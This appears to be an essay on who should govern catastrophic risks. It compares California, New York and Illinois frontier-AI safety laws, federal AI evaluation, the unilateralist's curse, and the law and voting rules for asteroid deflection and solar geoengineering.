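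Local officials can also know things that national experts do not. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that should have been empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. A congressional committee later criticized the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for responding slowly and refusing to test the samples. The agency could have identified what was in the containers, but it was unlikely to find them without someone who had seen the building up close.

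### What the state AI laws require

California's first bill on catastrophic AI risks, SB 1047, went further than any state law enacted since. It covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Critics cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the computing threshold would go out of date, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that were just as capable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost.

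Newsom then asked for advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group endorsed no bill and proposed the principle "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so they would design and publish their own safety plans, and the government would check their claims. The legislature credited the group when it passed SB 53 in September 2025. It also weakened the bill with late amendments, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

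New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

All three laws cover "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the definition of catastrophe, which is nearly identical in each state: a single incident in which a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes more than $1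 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped human control.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
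| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

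The states' threshold for a catastrophe is far below the ten million deaths in the most common definition of a global catastrophe. The lower threshold does no harm, since a rule that applies at 51 deaths also applies at ten million. The penalties are a greater weakness, because the fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for any large developer. Even a company that only just qualifies as one takes in about $1.4 million a day.

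The three laws also leave out SB 1047's central duty. Under them, a company must follow the plan it has written, but no state official decides whether the plan is good enough. This lets legislators regulate a subject they understand poorly, but they have to trust the companies' judgment.

The European Union asks more of developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission regulates for 27 countries and has its own AI Office, but it still recruits outside scientists to advise it.

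American cities are unlikely to repeat what Cambridge did. California and Illinois forbid their local governments to regulate frontier AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who checks the companies' claims

California has very few people to do the verifying. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two new posts at the Office of Emergency Services to set up the reporting system and eight at the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Together they would cost about $2.8 million a year. The Office of Emergency Services had 1,914 posts in the same budget but has struggled with a simpler technical project, a digital system for emergency calls. It planned to finish the system by 2022 for $132 million, but has spent $457 million and now expects to finish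 in 2030.

New York and Illinois require large developers to pay assessments that cover the administering agency's expenses, so neither office depends on the state's general budget for its staff. New York's office can also write further rules on reporting and publication, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, which gives it experience with confidential reports from large companies, but not with testing AI models.

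Without testers, a state depends on others for evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Illinois addressed this objection by requiring an independent audit. The auditor must know the subject, have no financial interest in the company and accept no fee that depends on the result. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it disappeared during negotiations that industry strongly influenced. Even in Illinois, auditors check mainly whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

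The supply of independent experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, shows how often the same people move between policy work, government and AI companies. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, now works at the AI company Anthropic. Ball, who doubted California's expertise in 2024, advised on the guide and now works at OpenAI. States can learn a great deal from such people but have to compete with the companies' salaries to keep them.

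Money explains much of this gap. Britain gave its AI evaluators an initial £100 million in 2023, and California's economy is larger than Britain's. A state could afford a serious testing laboratory, but three states that each built one would pay three times for much of the same work.

### What federal evaluators know

Testers need to know which of an AI model's answers are correct to judge whether it gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and the correct answers are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024. State officials don't normally have access to the secret information needed for such tests, and they can't get it from a university.

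A state could hire outside experts to assess some of the biological and cyber risks from AI models. University virologists can judge much of what a model writes about viruses, and private security firms can test whether it can break into computers. But the state would still lack intelligence about which foreign governments or terrorist groups are trying to use the models, and that affects how dangerous a given ability is.

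Federal evaluators also have earlier access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI safety institute, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. But CAISI is small, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a federal testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The paper added that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

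California receives information that federal evaluators get only if a company agrees. SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of models that they use internally and may never release. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, runs a confidential portal for these reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But California lacks the means to test what companies report, and the federal government, which is better equipped to do so, has no statute that compels them to cooperate.

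### The federal position in December 2026

The Trump administration first tried to stop states from regulating AI with a December 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal grants. Six months later, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. It also found more state AI bills than the year before.

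In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. In return, the draft offered some of the expertise that states lack. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and let it license outside auditors, with penalties of $1 million per violation.

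In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal plan so far but thought its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told a news service that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a story carried by ArcaMax. Industry groups disliked other parts of the draft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the audits could expose trade secrets.

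The override has since shrunk. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, would have displaced only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. By December 4 Congress had three serious proposals before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model.

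For now, federal policy rests on a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow by the end of January. The accord reaches companies that a single state might struggle to influence, but they can leave it. They can avoid Illinois's audit requirement only by giving up business in the state.

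### How the industry and the states answer each other

The industry's supporters want a single national rule for much the same reasons as Ball and Rozenshtein. Londono (2026) made that case for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, and Thierer made it in his testimony to Congress, "AI at a Crossroads". A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation added that a farmer can build separate pens to satisfy California's rules on pigs, but a company can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, because one training run may last months and two versions would cost about a billion dollars.

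That argument has little force against the existing laws, which mainly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. It would be strong against a state that told companies how to train their models. A company that trains one model, writes one safety plan and reports every incident within 72 hours will meet most of the duties in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Each law also lets a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits as rigorous as its own.

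State leaders also argue that Washington has not used the knowledge it has. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. He blamed special interests for their refusal. Bullock's account of 2026 partly supports this complaint. Administration officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and changed their position only after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented cyberattack abilities. The government had classified information and its own evaluators throughout.

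The industry can reply that its critics now want federal experts in charge too. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory federal standards and independent testing, with states free to go further. Both sides see a need for federal expertise, but they disagree about whether states must stop regulating before it is in place.

States can pool what they learn. Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could send confidential AI safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Federal evaluators could tell a state whether a model had failed a test for nuclear risks without revealing the secret questions and answers. They have done something similar for Anthropic, which in 2025 announced a filter for dangerous nuclear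 conversations, built using warning signs that government experts had approved for sharing with the company. California, New York and Illinois have no such arrangement.

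## Who may decide for everyone?

A government can understand a danger well and still have no right to decide for everyone who faces it. Ball and Rozenshtein objected to one American state setting rules for the whole nation, and the objection is stronger when one nation acts for the world. People disagree partly because they use different standards of legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they dislike. Three standards are consent, accountability and results, and each ranks the levels of government differently. Consent requires that the people affected have agreed, directly or through their governments. Accountability requires that voters can remove the officials who decided. The standard of results requires that the decision makes people better off.

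| Standard | Worldwide treaty or body | National government | State or city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of those affected | Strongest, since nearly every country can take part | Weak, since even India has under a fifth of humanity | Weakest, since California has about 0.5% |
| Accountability to voters | Weakest, since officials answer to governments | Strong in a democracy | Strong in a democracy, and each vote counts for more |
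| Good results | Best for weakest-link goods and mutual restraint | Best for single-best-effort goods | Best where the state hosts the risky activity |

Each standard also has a flaw. A dictator's signature on a treaty counts as a country's consent, though the citizens had no say. Accountability does nothing for foreign victims. Results are the hardest standard to apply because nobody knows them in advance, and officials can justify almost anything by predicting that it will work. Consent and accountability are useful partly because they force officials to defend their predictions to people who may doubt them.

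Polls give only indirect evidence about which level of government people trust with global risks. In Gallup's 2023 poll of about 1,000 American adults, about two-thirds trusted their local government to handle local problems and nearly six in ten trusted their state government to handle state problems, while about a third trusted Congress. But someone who trusts the city to repair roads may not trust it to handle pandemics. In a 2017 poll for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish group, about seven in ten of some 8,100 adults in eight countries favored a new supranational organization that could make enforceable decisions on global risks. Respondents might withdraw that support the first time the organization decided against their own country.

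### Stopping an activity and intervening for everyone

A government acting alone can stop a risky activity of its own, as Nixon did with biological weapons. It can also intervene, which means doing something that changes the risk for everybody, such as deflecting an asteroid. Intervention needs more justification than restraint, for three reasons:

- **Who pays for a mistake.** If Nixon had misjudged, Americans and their allies would have borne most of the cost. If one country cooled the planet and the rains failed elsewhere, foreign farmers would pay.
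- **Whether others can opt out.** Other countries can continue an activity that one country has given up, but they cannot live in a different climate.
- **Whether anyone can undo it.** The United States could have restarted its weapons program. Nobody can call back an asteroid after it lands.

Restraint can also hurt outsiders, for example when a country stops exporting vaccines. California's car rules are an intermediate case, since they restrict an activity but pass part of the cost to buyers elsewhere.

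The harder objection is that doing nothing can be worse. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) describes a traditional argument about acts and omissions, in which a country that lets an asteroid fall where it was already heading has not caused the deaths, but a country that pushes it onto someone else has. People who judge only by results reject this distinction. They would approve of moving the impact from a city of ten million to a village of a hundred, even if the villagers never agreed to it. Someone who accepts the distinction might also allow the push in so extreme a case. The extra burden on interventions therefore justifies caution and consultation, but not a complete ban.

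### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives another reason to be wary of interventions. Suppose several governments could each take an action that would in fact harm the world. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges the action separately. The action happens if even one government goes ahead, so the government most optimistic about it decides for the rest.

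Let p be the chance that one government wrongly judges the action to be good, and n the number of governments. Each correctly holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each government independently has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 19% with two governments, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. The same arithmetic underlies Lerner's argument for redundancy, in which ten teams with a 10% chance each had a 65% chance of solving a problem. Adding independent actors raises the chance of a success that benefits everyone, but also of a mistake that harms everyone.

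Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

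They suggest three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. Each actor can also correct its own judgment. A government that finds itself the only one in favor should ask why all the others disagree, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the typical error and the typical value of an action both equal 1. A lone actor should then proceed whenever it estimates the action's value to be above 0, but with two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

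The third remedy is to act as the group decides, while remaining free to disagree. Governments could follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because the chance of a mistake would stay at 10% however many people could act. But obeying national law does not solve the problem between nations, because the country with the most optimistic legislature will permit what the others forbid.

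Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is a good objection to this deference. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also concede that where institutions already suppress useful initiatives, more conformity could make things worse. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, which raises the question of who should vote. If only governments able to act take part, two out of three voting in favor could overrule millions of people who would live with the consequences. Such a vote also leaves out governments that never developed the technology because they thought it dangerous.

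### When one refusal is enough

The same formula applies when every actor must agree and a single refusal blocks a useful action. The table compares four ways for five governments to decide, assuming each has a 10% chance of misjudging and their errors are independent.

| Decision rule | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a useful action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
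| One chosen government decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does best overall in this example, but much of its advantage depends on independent errors. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would probably be wrong together. Requiring more than a simple majority makes sense when a harmful action would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

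The UN Security Council is close to the last row, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Countries often use vetoes to protect their own interests, so useful measures may fail more often than they would from honest mistakes alone. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies compare ways of deflecting asteroids, also works by consensus. With 20 members, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting, it would fail to recommend a good plan about 18% of the time.

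Searching for asteroids doesn't raise either problem. A country that builds an unnecessary telescope wastes only its own money. Unilateral action is therefore easy to justify for surveys but hard to justify for any deflection that might follow.

### Where to push an asteroid

Almost everyone would welcome a successful asteroid deflection, but a partial one could move the impact from one country to another. Suppose an asteroid is heading straight for the center of the Earth and a push shifts its path by half the Earth's radius. Ignoring the Earth's gravity and rotation, it would still hit, about 3,300 kilometers from the original point, which is roughly the distance from Madrid to Moscow.

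*Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, a working draft by Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), examines this problem using a fictional asteroid impact that experts devised for a 2023 conference. Pushing the asteroid east was the shorter way to make it miss the Earth, but too weak a push could drop it on countries in southeastern Africa that had been in no direct danger. Pushing it west meant moving it more than twice as far and would take the impact point over the Atlantic, the south-central United States and northwestern Mexico, but fewer people live along that path. An American mission that pushed the asteroid east would put many Africans at risk to spare a smaller number of Americans and Mexicans. Byers and his co-authors note that it is normally illegal to impose a deadly risk on another country's people without that country's consent.

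SMPAG asked a group of legal experts how international law applies to such cases and published a summary (SMPAG, 2021). The conclusions are the experts' own and do not bind governments. The experts found that a state must try to protect its own population as far as its resources allow, but has no general duty to help other states in any particular way. If a state tries to deflect an asteroid and it lands in a different country as a result, the state would ordinarily have to pay for the damage, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state fully liable for harm that its space objects cause on the ground. The experts acknowledged some doubt about this, since the asteroid would do the damage and the spacecraft would only have redirected it.

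The experts were stricter about nuclear explosives, which may be the only option when an asteroid is very large or astronomers discover it late. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in space, and the experts rejected an exception for planetary defense because a device that can deflect an asteroid can also serve as a weapon. The 1963 test ban prohibits any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose. But Kendal and colleagues argue that the test ban was meant to protect the human environment and might not cover an explosion far from Earth.

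Necessity could excuse a state for breaking these rules if it had no other way to prevent a catastrophe, but not if its action seriously harmed another state's essential interests, as a badly aimed deflection would. Countries that agreed to a mission could not complain about it later, but silence would not count as agreement. The Security Council can authorize an action that would otherwise violate a treaty, while the General Assembly can only recommend one.

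Byers and colleagues point out that the UN Security Council can act fast. It passed a resolution the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a much more demanding one 16 days later. But it has only 15 members, so the other 178 UN members would have no vote on whether to move an impact toward them.

Current law discourages rescue because a country that tries and partly fails may owe enormous sums, while a capable country that does nothing owes nothing. Kendal and colleagues suggest borrowing from "good Samaritan" laws, which protect people who make an honest attempt at rescue. They also suggest that many countries could commission a launch together and share the liability, though they doubt that current law would recognize this. SMPAG is moving slowly. According to its *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), members were still collecting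 literature on the nuclear option, and their work on criteria for aiming a deflection had produced only one-page updates.

### Cooling the planet alone

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as volcanoes sometimes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

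The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, put the cost of offsetting this century's projected warming with geoengineering at roughly 8 billion dollars a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries free ride on each other's cuts. Geoengineering is so cheap that Weitzman instead expected a "free driver", the country that wants the most cooling and imposes it on everyone else.

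The free driver may not be making a mistake. In the unilateralist's curse, governments share a goal but disagree about the facts, so better evidence can help them agree. Weitzman's countries want different temperatures, and sharing evidence will not change that. He therefore proposed a population-weighted vote in which raising the level of geoengineering would require three-quarters of the votes, and a quarter would be enough to lower it.

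Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling. Without a rule, the country that wants 2 degrees sets the level, and the other four get more cooling than they want. Under Weitzman's rule, a proposal to go from 0 to 0.2 degrees passes with 80% of the votes, but a proposal to go from 0.2 to 0.5 fails with 60%, so the result is 0.2 degrees. Weitzman proved that this outcome minimizes total harm if, for every country, a degree of unwanted cooling is three times as bad as a degree of missing cooling. He chose the figure of three somewhat arbitrarily.

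Weitzman called his own proposal naive, and its voting weights are one reason to agree. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so they could block any increase or force a reduction. The United States, with about 4%, could do neither alone and would have little reason to accept the result. Weitzman may also exaggerate how easily one country could act. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so the country would have to keep flying to replace them, which would give others time to respond with sanctions or force.

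Some governments have begun to forbid solar geoengineering at home. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, announced that it would prohibit experiments after the American startup Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Baja California Sur without permission from the government or nearby communities. Semarnat's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), an unofficial translation of the announcement, adds that the company had not tracked or recovered the balloons and did not know what they had done. The amounts were tiny, between 10 and 500 grams per flight according to the website of Frank Biermann (2023), a critic of geoengineering, while the eruption of Pinatubo released about 15 million tons. The ministry cited a 2010 moratorium under the UN biodiversity convention, but the moratorium is not legally binding and the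 United States is not a party to the convention. A later government statement, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática*, presented the ban as a defense of sovereignty.

American states have followed. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida passed a similar ban in 2025, with up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Supporters in both states included people who believe ordinary aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying.

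All these bans are acts of restraint, so they need little justification to outsiders. They also do little to protect the citizens of the places that pass them, because particles released near the equator would spread around the world and cool Tennessee despite its ban. Their main drawback is that they may stop small experiments that could show whether the method is safe. A ban in one state only moves such research elsewhere, but if most careful governments forbade it, a desperate one might eventually use the method with less evidence.

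### Who judges extreme risks

Choosing interventions requires judging which dangers are worst, and a small group of scholars has made many of these judgments. Toby Ord's estimates, for instance, underlie Shulman and Thornley's case for American spending. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field has relied too heavily on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which aims to maximize total well-being and move beyond present human biology, and gives overwhelming weight to the far future.

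Cremer and Kemp object mainly that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. These views affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and they fear that policies built on such definitions could create new dangers. The field is centered in a few elite universities, wealthy donors fund much of it, and its ideas have reached prime ministers and the United Nations. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers and methods, and public deliberation over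 which risks are worth taking.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. A vote cannot settle how likely a virus is to escape, so expertise should count for more than representation on such questions. But how much freedom or money to give up for a lower risk is a question of values, and experts have no special claim to answer it. The public may also disagree with them. Nathan and Hyams cite survey research suggesting that people do not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes. If so, a more democratic process might lead to less spending on preventing extinction and more on smaller disasters.

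The public can usually deliberate about decisions that involve secrets, because officials usually need to hide only a few details. Citizens can decide whether their taxes should pay for research that makes viruses more contagious without learning how to do it, and a court or committee with security clearance can check the rest. The usual objection to public deliberation is that some decisions require secrecy or speed. For example, an assembly cannot openly debate whether to publish a recipe for a deadly virus if the debate reveals the recipe, and Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem for their own remedy of sharing information.

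The need for speed is a stronger reason to limit deliberation, but it applies only during an emergency. In 2020 astronomers discovered Comet NEOWISE, about 5 kilometers wide, only three months before it rounded the Sun. If a comet like that were heading for Earth, governments would have no time to debate who may launch a nuclear device or which countries may bear the risk of a failed attempt. They could settle those questions now, with every country taking part, while nobody knows whose territory would be in danger.
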